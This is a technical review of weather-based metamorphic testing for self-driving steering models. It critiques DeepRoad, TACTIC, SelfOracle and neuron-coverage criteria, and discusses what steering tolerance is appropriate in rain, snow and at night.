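In rain, Autumn has 5,279 inconsistencies at each of the four error bounds, from 10 to 40 degrees, so every flagged deviation exceeds 40 degrees. In snow, 10,239 of its 11,635 flagged deviations exceed 40 degrees. Chauffeur and Rwightman, by contrast, have many moderate deviations and few extreme ones.

Deviations this large are strange for the Udacity data. Tian and colleagues report that the recorded steering angles reach at most 25 degrees to either side, so two angles within that range can't differ by more than 50. Autumn would have had to steer hard left for one image and hard right for the other to exceed 40 degrees within that range, and it is unlikely to have done so thousands of times on a highway. If both groups measured the angle the same way, Autumn probably predicted angles that the human drivers never used. Poor visibility alone should produce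 errors of many sizes, so a jump from under 10 degrees to over 40 suggests that something in the model's processing failed.

Zhang and colleagues instead think Autumn may do badly because it is purely convolutional and doesn't use history, as a recurrent network like Chauffeur's does. The evidence for this is weak, because Autumn and Chauffeur also differ in other ways, and Rwightman can't serve as a further comparison because its design isn't public.

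Autumn uses some history because its input is optical flow. Ren, Gallo and colleagues (2018) note that the top-performing methods estimate flow from pairs of consecutive frames. So Autumn receives information about what has just changed in the image, but it doesn't keep a longer memory.

Flicker in the translated video is therefore another possible cause, though nobody seems to have tested it. If the flow calculation registered the flicker as movement, Autumn would receive an input unlike anything in its training data. Chauffeur would be less affected because it takes the images themselves as input. If flicker is the cause, many of Autumn's inconsistencies would result from the way DeepRoad makes its images, and would be weak evidence of how Autumn steers in real rain.

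But real rain might also disrupt optical flow. Zhang and colleagues note that their rainy images are less sharp than the originals and that this matches the real footage. Blur leaves fewer details to follow between frames, so the flow estimate could also fail with a real wet windshield, which would be a true weakness in Autumn.

A tester could look for the cause by computing the flow for both the source and translated videos. The car moves the same way in both, so the flow should be similar. Patches of random movement in the translated video would indicate flicker, and weak flow across the whole image would indicate blur. The tester could also check where the 5,279 frames are in the recordings, since a single long block would suggest a different problem from thousands of scattered frames.

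### The limits that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge

Zhang and colleagues base their claim that the translated images "can hardly be distinguished from genuine ones" on a handful of printed examples, which readers can compare with frames from YouTube. They call this method "less objective" and admit that they had no good standard for judging realism. They mention the Inception Score, which rates generated images by running them through an image classifier, but cite a study by Barratt and Sharma that found it unhelpful for comparing generators.

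DeepRoad also warns that a GAN's output isn't controllable, and that trees or cars may be missing from the translated images. It recognises this as a threat to metamorphic testing but doesn't report how often it happened, so readers can't tell how many of the inconsistencies came from images in which UNIT had changed something relevant to the steering.

The study was also limited by its simple models and the relatively small Udacity dataset. Zhang and colleagues expect a more complicated model trained on enough data to have far fewer inconsistencies. They tested only steering, not speed.

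### The input validator

The input validator compares each camera image with the steering model's training images. If the difference is too large, the system should not predict an angle and should advise the driver to take over. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that works well in sunshine but fails at night or in snow because it cannot detect the lane markings.

DeepRoad bases its validator on the result from learning theory that a trained model can be expected to have a low error rate only on inputs from the same distribution as its training data. The probability of a particular camera image under that distribution is too hard to calculate, so DeepRoad instead calculates the image's distance from the training images, in four steps.

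1. Extract the content features. VGGNet, a network already trained to classify photographs, processes the image. Each layer contains a number of filters, and each filter produces a map showing how strongly it responds at every position. Flattening the maps into rows gives a matrix F. Zhang and colleagues use F from one of the middle layers, conv3_2, as the content features.
2. Extract the style features. For a later layer, conv4_1, they calculate the Gram matrix, G = F Fᵀ. Each entry multiplies two maps position by position and adds up the products, so it is large when two filters respond strongly in the same places. Because the sum runs over the whole image, it describes texture but not location. Falling snow would give a similar G whether most of the flakes were on the left or the right.
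3. Reduce the features to three numbers. They join F and G into one long vector for each image, then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. Each image becomes a point in three-dimensional space.
4. Measure the distance. The validator calculates how far the new image's point is from the points for 600 randomly chosen training images, and averages the 100 smallest distances. It rejects the image if the average reaches a threshold θ.

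Written as a formula, the validator accepts an image i if

(1/N) Σ_{k=1}^{N} min_k ‖h(i) − h(j)‖₂ < θ

where h(i) is the image's point after the first three steps, j runs over the 600 training images, min_k is the k-th smallest distance, and N is 100. Zhang and colleagues average many distances because a strange image might happen to lie close to a single unusual training image. The content and style features here come from a fixed calculation and are unrelated to the content and style codes that MUNIT learns.

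To test the validator, Zhang and colleagues used 600 images each of sunshine, rain and snow, reduced to 120 by 90 pixels. The sunny images came from the Udacity test set and the others from YouTube. Most of the sunny points lay among the training points, while the rainy and snowy points formed separate clusters. With a threshold of 2.5, the validator rejected all of the rainy images, 85 percent of the snowy ones and 21 percent of the sunny ones. Without the VGGNet features, the points for all three conditions lay among the training points, so the validator needed those features to separate them.

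These percentages probably overstate how well the validator would work on new data, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of 2.5 after plotting the distances for the same images and didn't test it on others. Even with a threshold chosen on these images, the validator would reject about one in five ordinary sunny frames. These would be false alarms to a driver, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as outliers.

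The test also can't separate the effect of weather from other differences between the video sources. All the sunny images came from Udacity's recordings, like the training images, and all the rainy and snowy ones came from YouTube. The validator may have responded to a different lens, road or type of video compression. Zhang and colleagues observe that the rainy and snowy clusters are compact, and suggest that bad weather makes the texture uniform and leaves less content in the image, but frames from a single video would form a compact cluster in any weather. A sunny YouTube video would have been a useful control, because if the validator had rejected it too, that would have shown it wasn't detecting weather.

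PCA may also have made the task easier. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to a combined set with equal numbers of input and training images. When half of the images are rainy, the difference between rain and sunshine is likely to be one of the main ways they vary, so PCA will tend to preserve it. In a moving car, the first rainy frame arrives after thousands of sunny ones, and the same calculation might give that difference much less weight.

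### Testing in snow and refusing to drive in it

DeepRoad's metamorphic test and its validator treat bad weather in conflicting ways. The test counts a change in a model's steering in snow or rain as a possible fault, but in the experiment the validator rejected most real snow images and all real rain images as outside the model's scope. In a car with the validator installed, the steering model would rarely receive such images, so its inconsistencies on them would be weak evidence of how the whole system behaves.

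Using the two halves at different stages is one way to reconcile them. Zhang and colleagues describe offline tests as a way to show developers what training data to add, and the validator as protection against inputs the model can't handle. A developer could use the validator until the model had learned to drive in snow. But then an inconsistency in an offline test mainly confirms that a model trained in sunshine hasn't learned about snow, which the developer already knew. The test would be more informative for a model meant to handle snow.

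Zhang and colleagues tested the validator only on real images, to ensure authentic inputs. They could have learned more by also running it on the translated images. If it had accepted most of DeepRoad's snowy frames while rejecting real snow, the translations would have been closer to the sunny training data than real snow is. They could also have checked whether the steering changed most on the images farthest from the training data. Without that comparison, we don't know whether the validator rejects the images that cause steering errors or only those that look unusual.

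### How the validator performed in SelfOracle's tests

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Stocco, Weiss and colleagues tested how well DeepRoad's validator predicts driving failures. They compared it with SelfOracle, their own tool for warning that a car is about to crash or leave the road. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they let the driving models control a simulated car, so they could record actual failures.

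SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on ordinary driving, the autoencoder should reconstruct familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle measures the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction, smooths it over several frames, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Stocco and colleagues set this threshold using only normal driving, by fitting a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors and choosing the value that would give a false alarm rate of either 5 or 1 percent.

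Three driving models (DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur) each drove two laps of each of three tracks in the Udacity simulator under eight conditions: the normal one, a day–night cycle, rain, fog, snow, and the cycle combined with each kind of weather. The simulator drew the weather without a GAN and varied its intensity over 60-second periods. An alarm counted as a successful prediction only if it came during a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

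DeepRoad's code wasn't available, so Stocco and colleagues wrote their own version of the validator from the published description. They gave it 3,000 training images instead of 600, increased the image size to 224 by 224 pixels, and averaged the 500 smallest distances. These are the totals for all three driving models with the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms:

| Detector | Failures predicted, out of 526 | False-alarm rate, changed conditions | False-alarm rate, normal conditions |
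|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 405 | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Simple autoencoder | 381 | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 294 | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 19 | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| DeepRoad's validator | 172 | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The variational autoencoder predicted 77 percent of the failures and DeepRoad's validator 33 percent, with fairly similar rates of false alarms. In the changed conditions, the validator raised 172 correct alarms and 1,246 false ones. It took about 45 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 3 for the autoencoders, and Stocco and colleagues warn that its running time depends heavily on the size of the training set.

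They conclude that SelfOracle outperforms DeepRoad in all respects, but this isn't true of every version at every threshold. The convolutional autoencoder predicted far fewer failures than the validator, as did a version based on a recurrent network, which predicted 50. A fairer basis for the claim is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect detector. DeepRoad's validator scored 0.159, and SelfOracle's five versions scored between 0.255 and 0.329.

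The way Stocco and colleagues set the threshold may have disadvantaged the validator. They justify the gamma distribution by the way squared pixel errors add up, and that argument doesn't apply to distances between VGGNet features. When they aimed for 1 percent false alarms in normal conditions, the validator produced 4.0 percent and the variational autoencoder only 0.2 percent. But the validator still came last on precision–recall scores, which don't depend on how the threshold is set.

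Zhang and colleagues designed the validator to reject unfamiliar images, but in this comparison Stocco and colleagues scored it on predicting failures. If it rejected a frame of light rain and the car then drove on safely, they counted a false alarm, even though the validator had worked as designed. The 33 percent therefore doesn't contradict the rejection rates of 100 and 85 percent for real rain and snow. It shows that an image can look unusual without causing a failure, and that many failures follow images that the validator accepts.

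Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021) also used autoencoders and the Udacity simulator in *DeepGuard*, which they reported outperformed both SelfOracle and DeepRoad. Its best version predicted 93 percent of failures for Chauffeur, 83 percent for DAVE-2 and 80 percent for Epoch. These failures, which they call "inconsistent behaviour", are collisions and lane departures, whereas DeepRoad counts differences in steering.

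*Predicting safety misbehaviours in autonomous driving systems* (2024) reports that measuring the driving model's own uncertainty works better than using autoencoders. The most successful method was deep ensembles, which train several copies of a model and treat disagreement between their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. This method detected most failures without false alarms, even with relatively few copies.

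## TACTIC: searching for the weather that causes most errors

DeepRoad generates one version of rain for each frame, so a steering model that passes its test may have received only an easy version. TACTIC, which Li and colleagues presented in 2021 at the machine-learning conference ICML, searches many versions for those that change the model's steering most. It uses MUNIT, which generates a new version of a frame from a content code for the scene and a style code for the look of the weather.

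Each style code stands for one condition, such as a particular rain with its own light, clouds and wetness. The codes for rain form a space of possible rains, and night, snow and sunshine each have their own space. A tester can apply one code to a whole recording, so that every frame shows the same rain, measure how much the model's steering changes, and try another code. Li and colleagues call a condition in which the model is especially prone to errors a critical environmental condition.

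A driving simulator can also vary the weather, but Li and colleagues argue that its settings can't fully describe a real condition, such as how much snow has piled up on a street. MUNIT learns the conditions from video, so nobody has to describe them.

### The search algorithm

For a given driving model and type of weather, TACTIC searches with a (1+1) evolution strategy, one of the simplest search methods. It keeps one candidate at a time, makes one altered copy, and continues with the better of the two.

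1. Train MUNIT on the sunny driving frames and on video of the target weather.
2. Draw a style code s at random.
3. Mutate s to get a new code s′.
4. Translate the whole test set with s′, run the driving model on every translated frame, and calculate a score, the fitness of s′.
5. Keep whichever of s and s′ has the higher fitness.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the fitness has not improved for 100 steps in a row, then save the current style.
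7. Start again from a new random code until four styles have been saved.

Li and colleagues stopped at four because further styles added little to the test coverage, one of the two quantities in the fitness.

The method needs only the fitness values, not gradients through the translator, but it takes a lot of computation. The test set has 5,614 frames, so the last 100 unsuccessful steps alone require more than 560,000 translations. Finding one style took about 15 hours, and finding all four for one weather type and one driving model took about 60. Li and colleagues consider this worthwhile because testing the same range of conditions on real roads would take far longer.

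### The fitness function

The fitness of a style is

F(s) = Fc(s) + norm(Fd(s))

where Fd measures how much the steering changes and Fc how much new neuron coverage the style adds. Li and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight and left other weightings to future work.

The steering term is an average over all n frames:

Fd(s) = (1/n) Σ |M(i) − M(τ_s(i))|

Here M(i) is the angle the model predicts for source image i, and τ_s(i) is the same image translated with style s. The function norm(x) = x/(x + 1) maps the average into the range from 0 to 1, so it is comparable with Fc.

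Because Fd is an average, the search doesn't directly maximise the number of inconsistencies. Suppose one style shifts the steering by 9 degrees on every frame, while another shifts it by 20 degrees on 40 percent of the frames and has no effect on the rest. Under an error bound of 10 degrees, the first style produces no inconsistencies and the second produces about 2,250. Yet the first has the higher Fd, because its average shift is 9 degrees and the second's is 8.

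The squeezing also means that further increases in steering change add less and less. If the angles are in degrees, an average change of 1 degree scores 0.50, 10 degrees scores 0.91 and 20 degrees scores 0.95. Going from 10 to 20 degrees adds only 0.04, and a style could gain as much by reaching 4 percent of the regions not yet covered. In radians, the same step would add 0.11. The formula doesn't specify a unit, so the balance between the two terms depends on which one is used.

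### Neuron coverage: KMNC and NBC

Li and colleagues added coverage because a search for large errors alone might find the same kind of error repeatedly. Coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where code coverage is the share of a program's code that a set of tests has run. A neural network runs all its code on every input, so testers look at its neurons instead. DeepXplore originally defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

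TACTIC uses two finer measures from DeepGauge, a set of coverage criteria that Ma and colleagues published in 2018. Both start by running the driving model on its training images and recording each neuron's lowest and highest output.

k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's recorded range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the test images reach:

KMNC = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

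Li and colleagues set k to 1,000. If a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 5 in training, each section is 0.005 wide, and an image that produces an output of 2.301 covers one section, from 2.300 to 2.305.

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts outputs beyond the recorded range. Each neuron has two such regions, one below its lowest training output and one above its highest:

NBC = (neurons that went above their range + neurons that went below it) / (2 × number of neurons)

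For the same neuron, an output of 5.4 covers the upper region. KMNC ignores that output because it lies outside all 1,000 sections.

The coverage term of the fitness is then

Fc(s) = |Rs| / |Rt|

where Rt is the set of regions that the search hasn't yet covered and Rs is the part of it that style s reaches. A style that only repeats what earlier styles did gets an Fc of zero, which should push the four saved styles apart.

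With NBC, a style scores well if its images push neuron activations outside the range seen in training. Unfamiliar weather could do this, but so could a smeared or broken image.

### The experiment

Li and colleagues tested three steering models: Dave-orig, an open-source copy of NVIDIA's DAVE-2; Dave-dropout, a shorter version with dropout; and Chauffeur. They translated the 5,614 frames of the shorter Udacity test episode into night, sunshine, rain, daytime snow and nighttime snow. For Chauffeur, they measured coverage only in the convolutional part because coverage measures work less well on recurrent networks.

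The videos of each type of weather came from YouTube. The paper's references list five, apparently one for each type, including the snowy drive in Greenville and the rain-on-a-car-roof recording that DeepRoad had used. All the rain that TACTIC searches therefore seems to come from a single recording. MUNIT can vary what it learned from that hour of rain, but it has no examples of drizzle on another road or of a cloudburst seen through another windshield. A search that found no serious errors would therefore be weak evidence about how the driving model handles rain in general.

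Li and colleagues compared TACTIC with three baselines. "Random styles" uses four randomly drawn codes unchanged. "Random search" keeps TACTIC's fitness function but replaces its evolution strategy. The third is DeepRoad, retrained on the same images as TACTIC's translators. Li and colleagues report results for Dave-orig with NBC in the fitness function, and say that the other models and KMNC gave consistent results.

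### Results on Dave-orig

The comparison with DeepRoad uses one TACTIC style at a time, averaged over the styles found, so that both methods have 5,614 pairs of images. These are the inconsistencies at an error bound of 10 degrees, with their share of the 5,614 pairs:

| Condition | DeepRoad | TACTIC, per style |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 613 (11%) | 4,885 (87%) |
| Sunshine | 355 (6%) | 709 (13%) |
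| Rain | 487 (9%) | 3,036 (54%) |
| Snow by day | 1,250 (22%) | 3,708 (66%) |
| Snow at night | 3,189 (57%) | 5,041 (90%) |

The gap widens at larger bounds. At 40 degrees, DeepRoad has 9 inconsistencies at night and none in rain, while a TACTIC style averages 1,621 at night and 305 in rain.

These TACTIC figures probably come from a single run. Li and colleagues say they ran each case ten times and averaged the results, but every TACTIC count in this comparison is consistent with a multiple of one quarter, as expected from averaging the four styles of one run. Their other results imply ten-run averages of about 2,449 inconsistencies per style in rain, a fifth fewer than in the table, and 4,669 at night. With either set of figures, TACTIC finds several times as many inconsistencies as DeepRoad.

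The other two competitors show where the difference comes from. Here each method has four styles and therefore 22,456 pairs of images, again at 10 degrees:

| Condition | Random styles | Random search | TACTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 13% | 71% | 83% |
| Sunshine | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Rain | 7% | 16% | 44% |
| Snow by day | 16% | 43% | 60% |
| Snow at night | 33% | 86% | 93% |

Without a search, MUNIT's random styles cause about 743 inconsistencies per style at night, a little more than DeepRoad's 613, and fewer than DeepRoad in the other four conditions. Nearly all of TACTIC's advantage therefore comes from choosing the styles. Its counts come from some of the worst translations that a long search could find, while DeepRoad's come from one translation that wasn't selected for difficulty. The 87 percent at night therefore doesn't mean that the model would fail on 87 percent of frames on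 an ordinary night.

For night driving, the choice of search method matters less than having a fitness function, since random search already reaches 71 percent. The evolution strategy improves on random search much more in rain, and more still for extreme errors. At night it finds 4,304 deviations above 40 degrees, while random search finds 9. The two methods may have had different amounts of computing time, because a search that stops after 100 steps without improvement runs longer if it keeps improving.

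### Sunshine as a rough baseline

The sunshine condition can serve as a control that DeepRoad's experiment lacked. Zhang and colleagues already class the Udacity frames as sunny, so translating them into sunshine should hardly change the weather. But the translator still redraws every pixel, and the new look comes from a video of a California freeway, filmed with another camera in different sunlight.

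DeepRoad's translator produced 355 inconsistencies in sunshine and 487 in rain at 10 degrees. If the sunshine count is the effect of redrawing alone, rain adds only about 130, or 2 percent of the frames. At 20 degrees, sunshine had 40 inconsistencies and rain had 20. Random MUNIT styles also produced many inconsistencies in sunshine at 10 degrees, 1,301 compared with 1,485 in rain. Much of the rain count may therefore come from the translation or the change of footage. Li and colleagues instead treat sunshine as one more environment in which a model can fail.

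The baseline is rough because each condition has its own trained translator, which may be better or worse than the others. Sunshine also varies, and glare or a low sun could cause real errors. The totals don't show whether the same frames fail in both conditions, so subtracting one count from the other isn't strictly justified. Translating Udacity frames into the style of other Udacity frames would be a cleaner control, because the camera, road and weather would all stay the same.

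Night and snow stand out more clearly. DeepRoad produced 3,189 inconsistencies for snow at night, nine times as many as for sunshine, and the styles that TACTIC found in rain produced over four times as many as those it found in sunshine. Competent redrawing of the frames can't explain differences this large, so either the conditions affect the model or the translator distorts frames more in some of them.

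### Styles for which the translator fails

Nothing in F(s) keeps the translated images valid. If a style makes MUNIT erase the lane markings or bend the edge of the road, the steering changes and Fd rises. If it fills the frame with textures that no camera would record, neuron activations leave their usual range and Fc rises too. F(s) doesn't distinguish such a style from one that shows a difficult but possible night. The search runs for at least 100 steps, so it has many chances to find weaknesses in the translator instead of the driving model.

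The extreme deviations suggest this may have happened. For snow at night, a TACTIC style changes the steering by more than 40 degrees on 2,843 frames, about half the recording. Many of these deviations probably involve angles that the human drivers never used, as with Autumn's results in DeepRoad. Unlike DeepRoad, TACTIC also selects styles that produce large deviations.

MUNIT learned to draw styles sampled from a standard Gaussian distribution, so its output is most reliable for codes near the centre of that distribution. Nothing in the seven steps keeps the mutated codes near the centre, and a long series of successful mutations could carry a code far from it. If random search draws each code afresh from the Gaussian, that would explain why the evolution strategy finds hundreds of times as many extreme deviations at night as random search does. A rare but legitimate combination of features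 could explain it too. Li and colleagues could have distinguished the two explanations by reporting how far the saved codes lie from the centre.

They did survey 34 people about 20 of TACTIC's images, a tiny sample of the 112,280 that one run produces for each driving model.

In an independent test, Attaoui and colleagues applied TACTIC to 220 street photographs from Cityscapes, in five weather conditions, and checked how well a segmentation network, which labels every pixel by type of object, found the cars. They measured the overlap between predicted and true car pixels. For sunshine, night and snow at night, the median overlap was 80 to 90 percent and the images looked realistic. For rain and snow by day, the median was 10 percent because the translated images were unrealistic and contained no recognisable cars. They concluded that such images are useless for testing.

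This result suggests that some of TACTIC's steering tests may be invalid, but it doesn't measure how many. Cityscapes shows mostly German city streets, which may be harder for a translator trained on American driving videos. The overlap figures also contradict each other. Daytime rain and snow images make up 40 percent of the 1,100 images and none scored above 36 percent, yet the summary for all the images puts only one in twenty below 69 percent. The finding that cars are missing doesn't depend on those figures, and a steering test on the same images might still have counted each pair with a large change in steering as a fault in the model.

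A fitness function can include a validity check. In their testing tool DESIGNATE, Attaoui and colleagues use a GAN to make a simulator's street scenes look real. They give an image the worst possible fitness if the network's overlap score falls by more than 0.1 between the simulated and realistic versions, a threshold they chose after looking at examples in which the GAN had removed a car. They expect the network to do better on the realistic version, so a sharp drop is suspicious. In a weather test, however, the tester is looking for sharp changes, so the same rule would discard real faults along with broken images. TACTIC would need a check that doesn't use the driving model's output, such as comparing the position of the road's edges before and after translation.

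### Conditions without a readable meaning

Even a valid critical style is hard to use, because TACTIC returns it as a list of numbers, no part of which represents rainfall alone. In a simulator, a tester might learn that a car fails once rain exceeds a certain number of millimetres per hour, and the manufacturer could set a limit there. With TACTIC, someone has to look at the translated frames and describe what they have in common, and two people might describe them differently.

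The codes don't form a scale of severity. A code halfway between those for light and heavy rain may not produce moderate rain, so a tester can't use the search to find the severity at which errors begin. The codes also don't come with probabilities, so a developer deciding which faults to fix first can't tell whether a critical rain occurs every autumn or never.

Li and colleagues also suggest adding frames in the critical styles to the model's training data, which they left to future work. This use doesn't require an interpretation, but the frames must still be valid, because frames with displaced lanes and the old steering angles would teach the model to steer wrongly.

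### Whether higher neuron coverage makes a better test

Li and colleagues justify the coverage term by citing earlier work, which they say "has proved" that raising coverage leads to more diverse behaviour. By then, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues had already published evidence against coverage as a goal. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), they deliberately raised coverage and measured the effect on the tests.

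They started from two adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to alter a network's output. They added to each attack a term that spreads activity more evenly across a layer, so that inactive neurons switch on. By varying the strength of this term, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks. Six of the networks classified digits or small photographs, and two were versions of DAVE-2 that predicted steering from Udacity frames.

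Harel-Canada and colleagues then calculated how a test set's coverage correlated with how often the attack succeeded, how natural the images were according to two automatic scores, and how evenly the network's outputs were spread. For each property, they calculated 64 correlations across different combinations of network, attack and settings. If coverage is useful, these correlations should be strongly positive, which they defined as 0.7 or higher.

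| Property of the test set | Strong and positive, out of 64 | Negative, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Evenly spread outputs | 3 | 21 |

For the copy of DAVE-2, the correlations between coverage and successful attacks ranged from −0.45 to 0.30, depending on the attack and the coverage threshold. Across all networks, the average success rate fell from 65 percent without the extra term to 35 percent when the term was strongest.

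Some of that fall is unsurprising, because an attack usually does worse at its first goal when it must also pursue a second. But TACTIC's fitness function involves the same trade-off, so a style that increases coverage can displace one that causes larger steering errors. The naturalness result is more worrying for weather tests. If higher coverage tends to come with less natural images, Fc may push the search towards styles that a validity check would reject.

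The study doesn't settle whether coverage is useful for TACTIC. It measured the original, threshold-based coverage, not KMNC or NBC, and it changed individual pixels, whereas a style code changes the whole scene. Harel-Canada and colleagues also stress that they found a lack of correlation and don't claim coverage is useless. But they do object to making it the objective of test generation, which is how TACTIC uses it.

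Dola (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a separate network to judge whether inputs from three test generators were valid. All three generators produced many invalid inputs, which could inflate the coverage figures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment by Yan and colleagues in which retraining on coverage-guided tests raised coverage without a matching improvement in the models' quality. This result is relevant to Li and colleagues' plan to retrain on critical styles.

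TACTIC's results show that coverage and errors are only loosely connected. For snow by day, DeepRoad had slightly higher coverage than a TACTIC style on both measures, 45.2 against 41.8 percent for KMNC and 3.8 against 3.3 percent for NBC, but found only a third as many inconsistencies. If coverage measured the diversity of errors, DeepRoad's errors here would be more varied, but readers can't check this because Li and colleagues don't sort the inconsistencies by kind.

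The number of images also affects coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) reports that several older criteria depended more on the number of inputs in a test set than on their variety. These criteria measure each neuron separately, so every extra image is another chance to reach a new region. The same explanation applies to KMNC and NBC, although they could not be measured properly in that experiment, which used image-generating networks. TACTIC applies every style to the same 5,614 frames, so the number of images can't favour one style over another within a search. However, the coverage of four styles together, such as 73.7 percent for KMNC at night, isn't comparable with the 41.0 percent that DeepRoad reached with a quarter of the images.

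The 2021 paper proposes a criterion that considers the neurons of a layer jointly. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews that paper, so researchers still disagree about how to measure coverage.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from searching for errors directly. This criticism applies to TACTIC, which searches for both coverage (Fc) and errors (Fd). Its ablation study changed only the search algorithm, so it didn't separate their effects. Running TACTIC with Fd alone would show whether coverage contributes anything. If the four styles still caused as many inconsistencies, on as many different stretches of road, TACTIC could do without the coverage criteria KMNC and NBC.

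## Whether steering should stay the same when the weather changes

Even if every translated snowy frame matched a real photograph of the same road in snow, the test's verdict would still depend on the metamorphic relation, which assumes that steering should stay the same within an error bound. That assumption may be false in some weather, and the bound may be too tight or too loose.

### How much difference to tolerate

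DeepRoad and TACTIC use a fixed bound on the difference between two predictions:

|M(i) − M(τ(i))| ≤ ε

DeepTest's bound, which Tian and colleagues scaled with the model's usual error, applies to the difference from the human driver's angle, h(i):

(h(i) − M(τ(i)))² ≤ λ · MSE, where MSE = (1/n) Σ (h(j) − M(j))²

MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original images, and the tester sets the multiple λ. In degrees, the tolerance is √λ times the root mean squared error.

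An invented example shows how the two rules differ. Suppose a stretch of road needs 1 degree of steering, and a model predicts 12 degrees for the sunny frame and 1 degree for the snowy one. Under a fixed bound of 10 degrees, the difference of 11 counts as an inconsistency, even though the snowy prediction is exactly right. On another stretch, which needs 2 degrees, the model predicts 15 in sunshine and 14 in snow. The pair passes because the difference is only 1 degree, even though both predictions are badly wrong.

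DeepTest's rule gets both cases right. If the model's root mean squared error is 3 degrees and λ is 5, the tolerance is 6.7 degrees, so the first snowy prediction passes and the second fails. But snow didn't cause the second failure, since the model was just as wrong in sunshine. Unlike the fixed bound, which measures how much the weather changes the steering, DeepTest's rule measures the steering error whatever its cause.

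False alarms like the one in the first case require a large error on the sunny frame. This follows from the triangle inequality:

|h(i) − M(τ(i))| ≥ |M(i) − M(τ(i))| − |h(i) − M(i)|

If the sunny prediction is within 1 degree of the human driver's angle and the snowy prediction differs from the sunny one by more than 10 degrees, the snowy prediction is more than 9 degrees from the human driver's angle. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) reports average errors of about 0.9 degrees for Autumn and 1.4 for Chauffeur on the shorter Udacity test episode. For these two models, most deviations above 10 degrees should therefore be real errors, provided the human driver's angle is still correct in snow.

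DeepTest's rule gives a worse model a looser bound. With λ = 5 and the root mean squared errors that Ul Haq and colleagues report, the tolerance would be 2.7 degrees for Autumn and 5.1 for Chauffeur. An error of 4 degrees on the same snowy frame would count as a fault in Autumn but not in Chauffeur, although both have the same room for error on the road. A fixed bound avoids this, but 10 degrees is lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues take any angle above 3 degrees in the Udacity recording to indicate a real bend, so a model could steer straight through such a bend in snow and still pass.

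The tolerance can also depend on how sharply the road turns. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, count a prediction as wrong if its error is at least a fraction α of the correct angle. With α at 0.1, the limit is 2 degrees on a bend that needs 20 degrees of steering and 0.1 degrees on a nearly straight road that needs 1 degree. They reason that small discrepancies matter less when the correct angle is large. The rule is very strict. A model that completed 96 percent of its simulated trips in a familiar town still failed it on 89 percent of frames, so the rule may help to rank models but can't be used to identify individual faults.

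It isn't clear what DeepRoad's 10 degrees measure. Ul Haq and colleagues follow Tian and colleagues in taking the Udacity angles to range from −25 to 25 degrees, and say they found no explicit statement of the unit anywhere else. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, write that DeepRoad's angles describe the steering wheel and range from −180 to 180 degrees. They scaled its 10-degree bound down to 1.39 degrees to fit their own range of −25 to 25. Dividing the bound by the 14.4-to-1 steering ratio they use to convert their own data would give 0.7 degrees instead.

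If Deng and colleagues are right, Autumn's deviations of more than 40 degrees in DeepRoad's rain could be as small as 6 degrees at the road wheels, well within the range human drivers use. A deviation of 10 degrees could therefore be a sharp swerve or a slight correction, depending on which reading is correct.

### Grip and the correct angle in snow

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) leaves out conditions that could change the correct driving action. Its example is snow, which lowers friction and so might require a different steering angle on the same road. The study kept 52 conditions, including fog, night and dust storms, but neither snow nor rain. One of the 52 is "winter", which may well lead a diffusion model to draw snow.

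The size of the effect depends on the road. At moderate speed, the angle of the front wheels in a bend is roughly the car's wheelbase divided by the radius of the bend. A car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase needs about 0.3 degrees for a highway bend with a 500-metre radius, and about 11 degrees for a street corner with a 15-metre radius. Tyres also slip sideways a little, and on snow they slip more for the same cornering force, so the driver usually has to turn the wheel further.

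If this raises the required angle by a quarter, the correction is less than 0.1 degrees on the highway and almost 3 degrees at the street corner. The highway correction is well within a fixed bound or DeepTest's, but it would break Codevilla and colleagues' rule, which allows only a tenth of the correct angle. The corner correction is within a bound of 10 degrees but exceeds the 1.39 degrees that Deng and colleagues use.

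This supports the usual argument for the relation, that a large deviation on the same road is suspicious in any weather. A correct driver may steer slightly differently on a snowy highway, but not by 10 degrees. The argument is weaker for sharp corners and tight bounds, and it fails where snow changes the best path, for example because a drift blocks part of the lane or other cars have cleared tracks to one side. DeepTest's rule has the same problem, since h(i) is the angle a human chose on a dry road.

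The objection about grip matters less for models that output the curve the car should follow than for models that output a wheel angle. DAVE-2, for example, outputs the inverse of the turning radius. Snow doesn't change the curve of the road, so the correct output stays the same as long as the best path does, and the car's control system has to set the wheel angle that produces it. Fog and darkness don't change the grip, so it is safer to assume that steering should stay the same in them than in snow.

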